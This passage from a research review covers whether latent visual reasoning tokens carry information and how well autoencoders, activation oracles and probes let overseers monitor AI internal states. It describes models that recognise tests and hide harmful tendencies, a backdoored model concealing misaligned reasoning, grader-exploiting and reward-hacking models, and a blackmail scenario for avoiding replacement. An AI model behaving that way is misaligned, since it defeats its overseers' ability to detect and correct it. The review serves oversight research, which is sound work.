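where ẑₖ is the vector that the model produces at step k, zₖ* is the target and γ sets how much the match counts. In all of these models except Monet, training also supplies the correct vector as the next input, whatever the model produced. In use, the model has only its own vectors, so errors can build up from step to step.

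Li, Shang and colleagues add 16 learned tokens to the end of the prompt instead of using helper images. In the first stage of training, they stop the question and the answer from attending to the image, so visual information can reach the answer only through the 16 tokens. The second stage restores normal attention. The model doesn't feed the tokens' outputs back in, so these are not latent reasoning tokens in Coconut's sense.

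On nine visual tasks, three models trained this way scored on average 3.4 to 6.2 percentage points higher than the same models fine-tuned directly on the same examples. The largest gain, from 23.3 to 50.7 per cent, was in matching object parts that have the same function. But after the second stage the answer can attend to the image again, so the higher scores do not by themselves show that the added tokens still carry visual information. *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (2026) proposes a permanent bottleneck, in which the recurrent states can access the image repeatedly but the answer can use only the last state.

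### Replacing the vectors

*Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested Monet, LVR and a similar model, Mirage, to see whether the latent tokens change with the input and whether the answer changes with the latent tokens. Across 100 varied examples, the latent tokens at a given step were very similar regardless of the picture and question, and they became more alike with each step.

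They then replaced all of Monet's latent tokens with one fixed vector. Accuracy rose by 0.5 per cent on V*, a test of finding small details in large pictures, and fell by 1.0 and 0.7 per cent on two other benchmarks.

To find out what the tokens contained, Li, Chen and colleagues wrote 30 new questions about the same parts of the pictures. Monet answered 76.7 per cent of them correctly with the picture, but with only its latent tokens it did worse than guessing from the wording of the questions. This is weaker evidence than the replacements, because the new questions asked about different attributes, and Monet would also have failed them if its tokens held only the answer to the original question.

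Viveiros and colleagues compared several replacements on VisCoT, a dataset that three of their four models had trained on. VisCoT includes the helper images, so the researchers could also supply the correct vectors. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with Monet and LanteRn tested before and after reinforcement learning (RL).

| Latent tokens | ILVR | LVR | LanteRn, before RL | LanteRn, after RL | Monet, before RL | Monet, after RL |
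|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 62 | 73 | 78 | 83 | 76 | 83 |
| Correct ones | 63 | 77 | 79 | 83 | 77 | 86 |
| From an unrelated picture | 64 | 73 | 78 | 82 | 75 | 81 |
| Zeros | 59 | 76 | 79 | 82 | 41 | 85 |
| None | 60 | 78 | 79 | 82 | 78 | 83 |

Some replacements do lower accuracy. Replacing the latent tokens with zeros cut the accuracy of the earlier version of Monet from 76 to 41 per cent. But removing the tokens altogether gave 78 per cent, so the zeros must have disrupted the model rather than deprived it of information it needed. On V* and another benchmark, BLINK, at least one uninformative replacement always kept accuracy within two points of normal, which is enough to show that a model can reach that accuracy without the content of its latent tokens.

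The correct vectors hardly helped either. The models therefore do more than produce poor latent tokens; they also make little use of good ones.

### Giving the vectors something to carry

Viveiros and colleagues blame the training data. If the helper image is only a piece of the original picture, the model can get the same information from the original and doesn't need to learn to use the latent tokens.

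They tested this by retraining LanteRn on pictures with the relevant part blacked out, so that only the latent tokens showed it. They also made a puzzle from Tetris-like shapes. The model sees a shape before and after a rotation and has to pick how a new shape would look after the same rotation. The helper image shows the rotation. As a baseline, they trained a model with meaningless placeholders instead of latent tokens.

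| Latent tokens supplied | Original pictures | Relevant part hidden | Rotation puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ones | 79% | 75% | 86% |
| From an unrelated helper image | 78% | 61% | 30% |
| Noise | 79% | 59% | 26% |
| Zeros | 80% | 59% | 25% |
| The model's own | – | – | 33% |
| Placeholders throughout training | 79% | 59% | 34% |

The model learns to use latent tokens when they hold something it can't easily get elsewhere, but it can't produce such tokens itself. On the puzzle, where chance is 25 per cent, the model's own latent tokens gave about the same accuracy as placeholders. They were also nearly identical from one puzzle to the next, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. The 86 per cent accuracy therefore shows that the model can use a visual step that an encoder has worked out for it, but not that it can work out a rotation itself.

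### Contents and markers

If the content of the latent tokens matters so little, something else must explain why models that use them often score higher. *Beyond Visual Memory* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the vectors separately from the markers at either end. It also introduced a model, MVH, designed to give the vectors the best possible chance of holding visual content. Half of MVH's training targets summarise regions of the helper image, and the other half represent the patches most relevant to the question. Its vectors varied more between examples than those of ILVR and Monet, with an average similarity of 0.68 compared with 0.96 to 0.97.

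Even so, replacing the vectors with zeros, random values or fixed values changed average accuracy by at most 2.7 points in any of six versions of the three models. The researchers also blanked out the picture and supplied the vectors that the model had produced when it could see it. For one version of MVH, accuracy was 0.845 with the picture, 0.228 without it and 0.276 with the saved vectors. The vectors thus recovered

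(0.276 − 0.228) / (0.845 − 0.228) = 7.8 per cent

of the loss, although few examples were suitable for this test.

Another test inserted vectors from one example into a second. The model then gave the first example's answer in only 5.3 to 12.7 per cent of cases, below the 25 per cent expected by chance. The inserted vectors came from real runs of the model, so the objection to using zeros and noise doesn't apply.

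The markers around the latent tokens mattered more than the tokens themselves. Guo and colleagues took the questions that a model answered correctly with latent tokens but not without them. When they kept the two markers and removed everything in between, most versions of MVH and ILVR still answered 78 to 100 per cent of these questions correctly. Monet after reinforcement learning was an exception. These percentages exclude questions that the model answered correctly only without latent tokens.

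Setting the markers to zero lowered average accuracy by 59 points in one version of MVH and 65 points in one version of ILVR, largely because the models kept starting new series of latent tokens and never finished. In a later version of ILVR and in Monet, doing so changed accuracy by at most two points. The markers may also make the model inspect the picture more closely, since MVH and ILVR focused attention on fewer image patches while producing latent tokens. But copying this attention pattern into another run did not reliably help more than focusing equally narrowly on random patches.

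### A model that seems to use its vectors

*UniVLR* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports the main opposing result. Most earlier visual models alternate between latent tokens and written reasoning, so the written part could account for all of their performance. *UniVLR* removes the written part. In training, the written reasoning was rendered as an image and placed beside the helper image, and the encoder's vectors for the combined picture served as targets. The finished model produces 12 latent tokens and then the answer. On V*, it scored 82.7 per cent, compared with 77.4 for the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 75.4 after ordinary fine-tuning.

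In a plot of last-layer vectors, UniVLR's latent tokens overlapped with image tokens and were separate from text tokens. This overlap is weak evidence of what the latent tokens do. Of the versions that Guo and colleagues tested, an early version of ILVR had the vectors closest to image vectors, yet changing them had little effect.

Better evidence comes from disturbing UniVLR's latent tokens, which lowers its accuracy. Setting the tokens to zero reduced accuracy on questions about several objects in very large pictures from 58.8 to 53.2 per cent, removing most of UniVLR's advantage over the original model, which scored 51.8. On questions about a single object, replacing the other latent tokens with copies of the first reduced accuracy from 78.8 to 73.0 per cent. The original model scored 80.3 on those questions, so the repetition probably disrupted UniVLR as well as removing information.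 Each test has only 100 questions.

Several differences could explain why UniVLR seems to depend on its latent tokens when the other models don't. It has no written reasoning to use instead, although its answer can still attend to the picture. Its training data also differed, because in the second stage Jiang and colleagues used visual searches, jigsaws and mazes, and discarded examples that the original model could solve without intermediate steps. Training on the unfiltered examples lowered its V* score to 79.1. This fits Viveiros and colleagues' explanation that models learn to use latent tokens only when they need them.

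The controls differed too. Jiang and colleagues disturbed the latent tokens with zeros, noise and repetition. Any of these can confuse a model even if it doesn't use the tokens' content, as zeros did in Monet. A fairer test would insert latent tokens from a different problem. *CALR* (2026) reports such a test on a related model, whose vectors were also trained on images of written reasoning. Accuracy fell by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1 without vectors of the normal kind, but it hardly mattered which problem the vectors came from. The same could be true of UniVLR. Its results show that the latent steps help, but not yet that they hold reasoning about the particular picture.

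*Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) uses a finer measure of how much an answer depends on latent tokens. It replaces the tokens that the answer attends to most and measures how far the probability of the correct answer falls. The probability falls further for a model trained with the paper's own method, ReaLVR, than for a comparison model, so the ReaLVR model's answers depend more on those tokens. The test does not show whether the tokens represent a sequence of visual steps.

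### Monitoring without a written trace

Monitorability is how reliably an observer can infer a property of a model's behaviour from its reasoning or internal states. In August 2026, Ferreira and colleagues compared the monitorability of written and latent reasoning. They used text-only models with a billion parameters, so the results don't directly concern images.

Researchers added a correct hint to each question, such as "I think the answer is 1020", and counted a model as relying on the hint if it changed its answer to match. They fine-tuned every model to rely on hints, then trained monitors to detect this reliance without seeing how the model would have answered with no hint.

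One latent model, CODI, learned mainly to reach the same internal state as a model that reasons in writing. The other, SIM-CoT, also learned to put enough information in each latent token for a separate decoder to reconstruct one written reasoning step.

Each score below is the probability that a monitor ranks a random case of reliance above a random case without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Every monitor that read text also received the question.

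| Reasoning | What the monitor uses | Maths | Maths, new dataset | Common sense | Common sense, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Answer | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| None | Internal vectors | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Written | Reasoning and answer | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Written | Internal vectors | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Latent (CODI) | Answer | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
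| Latent (CODI) | Answer and logit-lens words | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Latent (CODI) | Internal vectors | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Latent (SIM-CoT) | Answer and logit-lens words | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Latent (SIM-CoT) | Internal vectors | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that how easily a model's reasoning can be monitored depends more on the task and on access to the model's internal vectors than on whether the reasoning is written. In maths, written reasoning helps because it often exposes the model's reliance on a hint. The final answer contradicted the last calculation in 79 per cent of cases where the model relied on the hint and in 4 per cent of other cases. Such contradictions were much rarer in common-sense tasks, where it is easier to write an explanation that fits any answer.

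The scores for internal vectors are weak evidence that latent reasoning can be monitored, because these monitors read the vectors at the answer, not those in the latent reasoning. They worked just as well on models that did no intermediate reasoning. Using correct hints may also make the monitors' task easier. When a model almost always follows the hint, it is counted as relying on the hint mainly on questions it would have got wrong alone, so a monitor can score well by spotting hard questions. That would help to explain why monitors given only the question and answer scored 0.81 or more in maths. On the new common-sense dataset, the score of the monitor for SIM-CoT fell almost to chance.

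A readable translation of the latent tokens can also be uninformative. On common-sense questions, SIM-CoT's decoder produced sentences such as "People tend to go to a vacation in a house", whether the question was about the US gold reserve or a snake on a mountain.

### Whether written reasoning reveals use of the picture

Even written reasoning doesn't always show whether a model relied on an image or on text. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues, April 2026) tested this with geometry problems that appeared entirely inside an image. The researchers added a misleading text hint, such as "A professor at Stanford has indicated the answer is B." A model that switched from the right answer to the hinted one had followed the text over the image.

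One monitor was told about the hint and looked for its influence in the written reasoning. A second monitor, which wasn't told of any hint, judged whether the model had relied on the picture. The researchers scored both on a scale where 0.25 is chance and 1 is perfect. The first monitor did better on the two Qwen3-VL models trained to reason at length, while the second did better on two ordinary Qwen2.5-VL models. The models come from different generations, so training to reason may not be the only cause of this difference.

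In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B calculated an angle of 55 degrees, then chose the hinted answer, 90, without mentioning the hint. The monitor looking for the hint found nothing, but the monitor checking whether the answer followed from the picture flagged that it didn't. In another example, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking worked out the right length after a long analysis of the diagram, then chose a different one because the professor had said so. The written reasoning stated this openly, and the monitor looking for the hint caught it. The other monitor missed it among many correct remarks about the diagram and classified the answer as based on the picture.

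Written reasoning affects multimodal models' answers. In one study, on 436 problems shown only as images, it changed 162 of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's initial answers from wrong to right and 16 from right to wrong. But the study also found that models often settle on an answer early and use later steps to support it.

### A possible channel and a demonstrated one

A hidden channel would be a set of internal vectors that carry reasoning the visible text does not show. To demonstrate one, researchers need to find problem-specific content in the vectors and show that changing it changes the answer accordingly. Showing that the vectors are hard to read is not enough to demonstrate a hidden channel, since vectors that do nothing are also unreadable.

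Computation within a single pass meets this standard, as the swap of "spider" for "ant" inside Claude showed. There is some evidence that latent reasoning in text models does too. Ferreira and colleagues cite two studies. Cywiński and colleagues (2025) used activation patching and found that CODI's latent tokens can store intermediate results in arithmetic. Ramjee (2026) gave a Coconut-style model a backdoor, and probes detected misaligned reasoning in its latent tokens even when the output looked harmless. The second study shows that latent tokens can hide such reasoning if someone trains them to, but not that it develops without such training.

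For latent visual reasoning, the channel is so far only a possibility. LanteRn could use visual information that an encoder had put into its latent tokens, but it failed to generate useful tokens itself. Changing or removing the vectors in Monet, ILVR and MVH had little effect on accuracy, so a monitor that can't read them probably misses little of the reasoning behind the answers.

That may not last, because researchers are trying to make models depend on latent tokens. They use harder training tasks, bottlenecks and the removal of written reasoning to get a model to do more of its reasoning in vectors. If these methods succeed, people will be able to read less of the models' reasoning, and Jiang and colleagues themselves warn that this could make safety monitoring harder.

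## What tools that describe internal states in words can oversee

If models do more of their reasoning in vectors, an overseer who reads only their text will see less of it. One response is to translate the vectors into words. Vocabulary lenses do this one word at a time, and two newer kinds of tool write whole sentences. A natural language autoencoder describes a vector without being given a question, and an activation oracle answers questions about it. Researchers developed these tools on text, so it is uncertain what they can oversee in a model that also handles images, sound or actions.

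### From a vector to sentences

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build each autoencoder from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a short fixed prompt in which the vector h takes the place of one word's embedding, and writes a description z. The other, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads z without seeing h and produces a new vector. Training brings the two vectors together:

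loss = average of ‖h − reconstruct(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns from this error by ordinary backpropagation. The error signal cannot pass back through a choice of words, so the verbalizer has to learn by reinforcement. It writes several descriptions of the same vector, and training makes those that led to smaller errors more likely.

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

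FVE = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average vector. If vectors lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄, and the reconstructions miss by 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective does not require z to be readable or true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on another Claude model's summaries of the text leading up to each vector. They also penalised the verbalizer for drifting during the main training. The two copies could still have developed a private code, but paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French or shuffling their paragraphs lowered the FVE only a little, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

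An activation oracle is a single fine-tuned copy of the model. In the version by Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, the prompt contains a layer number, some placeholders and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the vector v under study is added to the oracle's own vector h at a placeholder, scaled to the same length:

new h = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

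The oracle learned from about a million examples with known answers. The examples were questions about a model's hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the passage that the vectors came from.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle found the word in only 21 per cent of cases, but the best earlier method that reads internal vectors found it in 4 per cent. On models that secretly followed encoded instructions, the oracle scored 59 per cent against 52 per cent.

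An oracle can miss anything that nobody asks about. An autoencoder needs no question, but it can miss content that takes up a small part of the vector, because mentioning that content improves the reconstruction only slightly. Such content can still matter a great deal, as the small J-space part of Claude's vectors does.

### Audits of Claude

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also describes safety audits with the J-lens, which ranks words by how much a vector tends to make the model say them. Gurnee and colleagues report that the lens returned words such as "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" in tests where Claude's text did not state such considerations. In some tests it returned "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised the scenario as artificial. When the researchers removed the directions for those words, the model sometimes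 showed harmful tendencies that the test had not revealed, so good behaviour in a test can depend partly on the model recognising that it is being tested.

The researchers knew in advance what was wrong with two of the models, because the faults had been introduced deliberately. The lens returned "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit the biases of the systems that graded it, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model that tended to write malicious code.

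A training experiment gives stronger evidence that the internal states behind such words affect behavior. Researchers trained Claude to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Claude then behaved better in the same situations without being interrupted, and the words "ethical", "honest" and "integrity" became readable in its internal states. Removing the directions for those words largely undid the improvement.

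Autoencoders can express more than single words. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The autoencoder's descriptions of the model's internal states repeatedly included the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker, even before the prompt contained a plausible cue. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. The finding is good evidence for the descriptions because the researchers could check the data without them.

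Whether a model has silently recognized a test is harder to confirm. In one scenario, Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. It declined without mentioning a test, but a description of its internal state included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". No record exists of what the model represented, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether such descriptions changed as expected across settings. The descriptions mentioned testing more often in tests than in ordinary use, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic.

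They counted a transcript as test-aware if a description at any of 50 random positions suggested it. A single mistaken description could therefore cause a false alarm, but the rule flagged only 2 of 50 coding transcripts from ordinary use, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

Anthropic, which develops Claude, has shifted more of its interpretability research to this kind of safety work. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the company sees a growing need for monitors that inspect a model's internal vectors directly, because models may do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

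### What changes with pictures, sounds and movements

The content in these audits could be put into words, and the tools had been trained on the same kind of vectors they were used to describe. Either condition may fail for a patch of a photograph, a slice of sound or a planned movement. There may be no words for the content, the tool may misinterpret an unfamiliar kind of vector, the text may be fluent but wrong, or it may correctly describe something the model doesn't use.

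Direct evidence is scarce. The two main 2026 evaluations of autoencoders, by Denamganaï and by Bazzani and Mossing, used only text. Gemma-3-12B, which Denamganaï studied, also accepts images and already has a published autoencoder, so applying that autoencoder to image positions would be an easy first test. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, 2026) describes the use of such open-ended tools on vision models as largely unexplored.

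### Content that no word fits

In *Beyond the Vocabulary*, Kitano, Nishida and colleagues (2026) searched for visual content without using words. They ran 740 photographs through Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B and applied independent component analysis to the vectors at each layer's image positions. This method finds directions along which the vectors' scores are as statistically independent as possible. They then interpreted each direction by looking at what its 100 highest-scoring patches had in common.

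Some directions picked out broccoli or zebras, while others picked out black areas, whatever the object, or patches near one corner of the picture. A direction counted as positional if the positions of its top patches varied by less than the size of one patch. Such directions became much more common in the deeper layers of Qwen3-VL but remained less common in the other two models. The method shows that position is easy to recover from the vectors, but it doesn't show that the models use these directions.

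A tool that writes sentences can name an object in a picture with a single word, such as "broccoli", but most positions have no word of their own, and a phrase like "near the lower right" is imprecise. LLaVA-1.5 divides a picture into 576 patches, so identifying one takes log₂ 576 = 9.2 bits, and naming the correct quarter of the picture supplies only 2. A sentence could also give the patch's row and column, so the obstacle is less language than training, because a verbalizer trained on vectors from ordinary text has little need to learn to write coordinates.

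Movements involve far more numbers. At OpenVLA's precision of 256 values for each of seven parts, a plan of 50 movements takes

50 × 7 × 8 = 2,800 bits

to specify. "Reach forward and close the gripper" conveys the goal but not when each part of the movement happens. In π0.5, a reconstruction that captured nearly all of the variance still made the robot fail almost every time once averaging had removed the order of its movements. An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 would therefore not show that a description had captured the timing. Force is another step removed, because these robot models output displacements and any information about force would have to be implicit.

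The same problem arises for sound. A description could mention a rising voice, but the features that make several audio models output "question" respond to a pattern that has no name.

### Readers that learned from text

The published autoencoders and oracles were trained on vectors from text positions. Image vectors differ from these in length and direction, and the rescaling that both tools apply removes only the difference in length. All image vectors share a component, which put "photo" at the top of Huang and Wang's readouts. That component might also lead an autoencoder to describe every image patch as part of a text about photography.

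The choice of layer could also matter more for images than for text. The Claude autoencoders read a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, and by then text positions may already have collected much of what they need from the picture. Even on text, reading a single layer can miss information. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) studied an autoencoder trained on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B. It did better on six secret words when given vectors from an earlier layer. A version that received 28 layers at once detected these words, and concepts inserted at layer 12, more reliably than the single-layer version.

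Researchers can also build tools that read other kinds of vector. Yamamoto and colleagues trained an oracle to read the internal vectors of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which generates a picture by removing noise in 28 steps. A small module compresses the generator's patch vectors into 64 vectors that a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, can take as input. They trained the oracle on about 2.5 million question-answer pairs about the finished pictures.

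At steps 6, 13 and 21, the oracle answered questions about the final picture better than a vision-language model given the unfinished one. It did badly when the researchers gave it no vectors or vectors from a different picture, so its answers did not come from the questions alone. Object placement and lighting were readable early, while textures, colours and fine details became much more readable later.

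The generator's vectors carry information from its written prompt, which could give the oracle an advantage over a model that sees only a blurred picture. Questions about details missing from the prompt, such as the colour of a letter, are a fairer test of visual content. The prompt can still suggest likely answers, but it stays fixed, so it cannot explain why accuracy on these questions tended to rise as the picture took shape.

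Yamamoto and colleagues also used the oracle to steer the generator towards a chosen attribute. Under the strictest limit on other changes to the picture, this succeeded 41 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for an existing steering method. The oracle had evidently found structure that affects the picture. But a vision-language model wrote the oracle's training questions and answers, so the study provides little evidence about content that is hard to put into words.

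Training an oracle on the right kind of vector can create new gaps in what it can report. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on models that each concealed a secret word. In the clearest case, oracles trained on models with the same secret named it 35 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for oracles trained on models with other secrets and 94 per cent for an oracle trained on the original, unmodified model.

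Probes could still find the word inside the oracles that failed to name it. The oracles probably learned to leave the word out because it was present throughout training and never helped them answer a question. If so, an oracle trained on photographs might fail to report what all its training photographs had in common.

### Fluent descriptions that are wrong

When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their autoencoder to a text about Korean historical records, the description it produced named a source that was not in the text. Such errors were common, and further training did not make them less common. Claims were more often right when they concerned the general theme rather than names or quotations, and when they recurred at several neighbouring positions rather than appearing once. Deleting true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the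 difference was too noisy to identify individual errors.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that a good reconstruction cannot rule out mistakes in the verbalizer's description. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "dog" for every cat and "cat" for every dog, and the reconstructor swapped the words back. The reconstruction would be just as good, but a person would read about the wrong animal. The paper also cites an experiment with an autoencoder that started out producing implausible claims. It reached nearly the same reconstruction score as a normal one, although only about a tenth as many of its claims were plausible.

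Denamganaï therefore measured what a reader of the descriptions can learn from them. For each of about 95 conversations, a language model wrote a short true account and several false versions in which one or two claims had changed. A judge, also a language model, then ranked the accounts using some piece of evidence. Its score counts only the improvement over evidence from the wrong conversation:

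gain = (score − score with shuffled evidence) / (perfect score − score with shuffled evidence)

If shuffled evidence gives 0.40 and the right evidence 0.52, the gain is 0.12/0.60, or 20 per cent.

| Evidence given to the judge | Gain |
|---|---|
| Conversation itself | 92–100% |
| Autoencoder description, Gemma-3-12B | about 25% |
| Autoencoder description, Qwen2.5-7B | 12% |
| Activation oracle's answer | 19% |
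| Logit-lens words | at most 7% |

The descriptions were much better at showing which conversation a vector came from, with gains of 58 to 74 per cent for Qwen. They convey the topic but lose most of the details that separate a true account from a similar false one. The oracle received only one general request, so more specific questions might have helped it.

A picture could make this worse, because a fluent writer can fill in what is usually true. A description of the three-legged ostrich might mention two legs because ostriches have two, and it would sound right to anyone who hadn't seen the picture.

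Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by adding a short final stage of training, in which a language model compared each description with the text and rewarded the true claims. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. An equivalent for images would need a judge that can check claims against the picture, and claims about the model's reasoning would still go unchecked.

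Imperfect descriptions can still be useful. Qwen3-8B was better at identifying a writer's native language, or a book's period, from descriptions of its own internal vectors than from the text. The vectors evidently contained information that the model did not use well when asked directly.

### Accurate descriptions of content the model ignores

An overseer usually wants to know why a model acted a certain way, and a correct description of a vector may not explain that. When Qwen2.5-VL-3B miscounted the legs of the three-legged ostrich, a description of its middle layers could have correctly mentioned three legs and still misled the overseer about the model's answer. Replacing the latent reasoning tokens of several visual models hardly affected their accuracy, so even a perfect translation of those tokens would explain little about how the models reached their answers.

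Bersia and Gaintseva found a possible example in text. Probes identified a model's secret word almost perfectly even while the model was answering an unrelated request, where the word had no obvious role in the answer. They caution that the probes may instead have identified which fine-tuned model a vector came from, since the same models appeared in the training and test data.

A description can also omit the cause of a model's answer. Denamganaï gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint, then removed the hint to see whether it had determined the answer. A linear probe could detect this from the internal vectors. The autoencoder descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them recovered little information about whether it had determined the answer.

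Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test and found that neither longer training nor a better design made descriptions more informative about a hint's influence. They suggest the vectors may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. Denamganaï's probe detected some of this information in at least two models, so a description can also omit information that the vectors contain.

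Editing a description provides a direct test of use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude to finish a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, the autoencoder's description mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and related words to match, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to Claude's internal vector:

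new h = h + α‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖, where Δ = reconstruct(edited z) − reconstruct(original z)

Claude then changed its rhyme about half the time, mostly to "mouse" or "house", but the edit might simply have made those words more likely. That explanation is less plausible for a second test, in which the edit named no particular number. Claude had been asked for an odd number while its instructions mentioned a reward for even ones, and it nearly always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd numbers much more common.

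### Detectors that need no words

A probe avoids the problem of vocabulary by returning only a score. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward by exploiting flaws in the task or its grading. These probes use little enough compute to run while the model works. A probe can also detect a sound pattern or a movement that has no name, if someone has labelled examples of it.

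Labelled text is easier to obtain than labelled pictures or recordings, so it is tempting to train a safety detector on text and apply it to everything. Whether this works depends on how the modalities are arranged. Suppose the first number in each vector marks the modality and the second marks a harmful request:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Text | (−3, 1) | (−3, 0) |
| Image | (3, 1) | (3, 0) |

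A detector could compute 0.5 × the first number + the second number + 1 and raise an alarm when the result is above zero. It would classify both texts correctly, with scores of 0.5 and −0.5. The images score 3.5 and 2.5, so it would raise an alarm for both. Testing the detector only on text could not have revealed this fault, because the first number is the same for every text.

Subtracting each modality's average, and dropping the constant 1, gives 0.5 for both harmful items and −0.5 for both harmless ones. This corrects a constant offset but not a difference in direction. If the image and text directions for harmful content were as far apart as those Lee and colleagues found for objects, a detector aligned with the text direction would pick up about half as strong a signal from images.

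A detector trained on text may also detect only the content of an image or recording that text can express. Qwen2-Audio classified a speaker's tone mostly from the words. A threat detector trained on transcripts could recognise threatening words in a recording but miss a threatening voice. It would need separate tests on harmless words in a threatening tone and threatening words in a harmless tone.

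Probes are also limited, since they find only what someone thought to look for. A written description can suggest a cause that nobody had considered, as it did with the faulty translations. Researchers can therefore use descriptions to form hypotheses and probes or experiments to test them.

### Checks an overseer would need

The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. An overseer can find the limits of a tool that describes internal states by testing its descriptions in cases where the truth is known.

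To test whether a description depends on what the model received, one can keep the question fixed and give the tool vectors from a different photograph or recording. If the description stays the same, it came from the question or from the tool's default tendencies. The replacement should be similar to the original, such as an ordinary ostrich in place of the three-legged one, because a tool that recognises only the general topic could pass the test if the two inputs were on different topics.

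Causal tests show whether the described content affects the output. One could change "three legs" to "two legs" in the description of a picture, use the reconstructor to convert the difference into a vector, apply it to the model's internal state, and check whether the model's count changes while its other answers stay the same. A failed edit would not prove that the content was unused, because a reconstructor trained only on text might produce a vector unlike any that a picture produces. Copying vectors between the two ostrich pictures does not require the reconstructor, so comparing the results of the two tests would show whether the model or the reconstructor was responsible for the failure.

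It is also possible to measure what a description leaves out. If a probe recovers some property from the original vector with accuracy A, and a second probe recovers it from the vector rebuilt from the description with accuracy B, then

share lost = (A − B) / (A − chance)

Suppose the property is which quarter of the picture an object is in, and it can be predicted with 85 per cent accuracy from the original vector and 40 per cent from the vector rebuilt from the description. Chance is 25 per cent, so the description has lost 45/60, or three-quarters, of the recoverable information, even if its FVE is high. The same calculation works for the pitch of a voice or the order of a robot's movements, if these are divided into categories. An oracle produces no rebuilt vector, but an overseer can ask it about these properties directly and score its answers against the known values.
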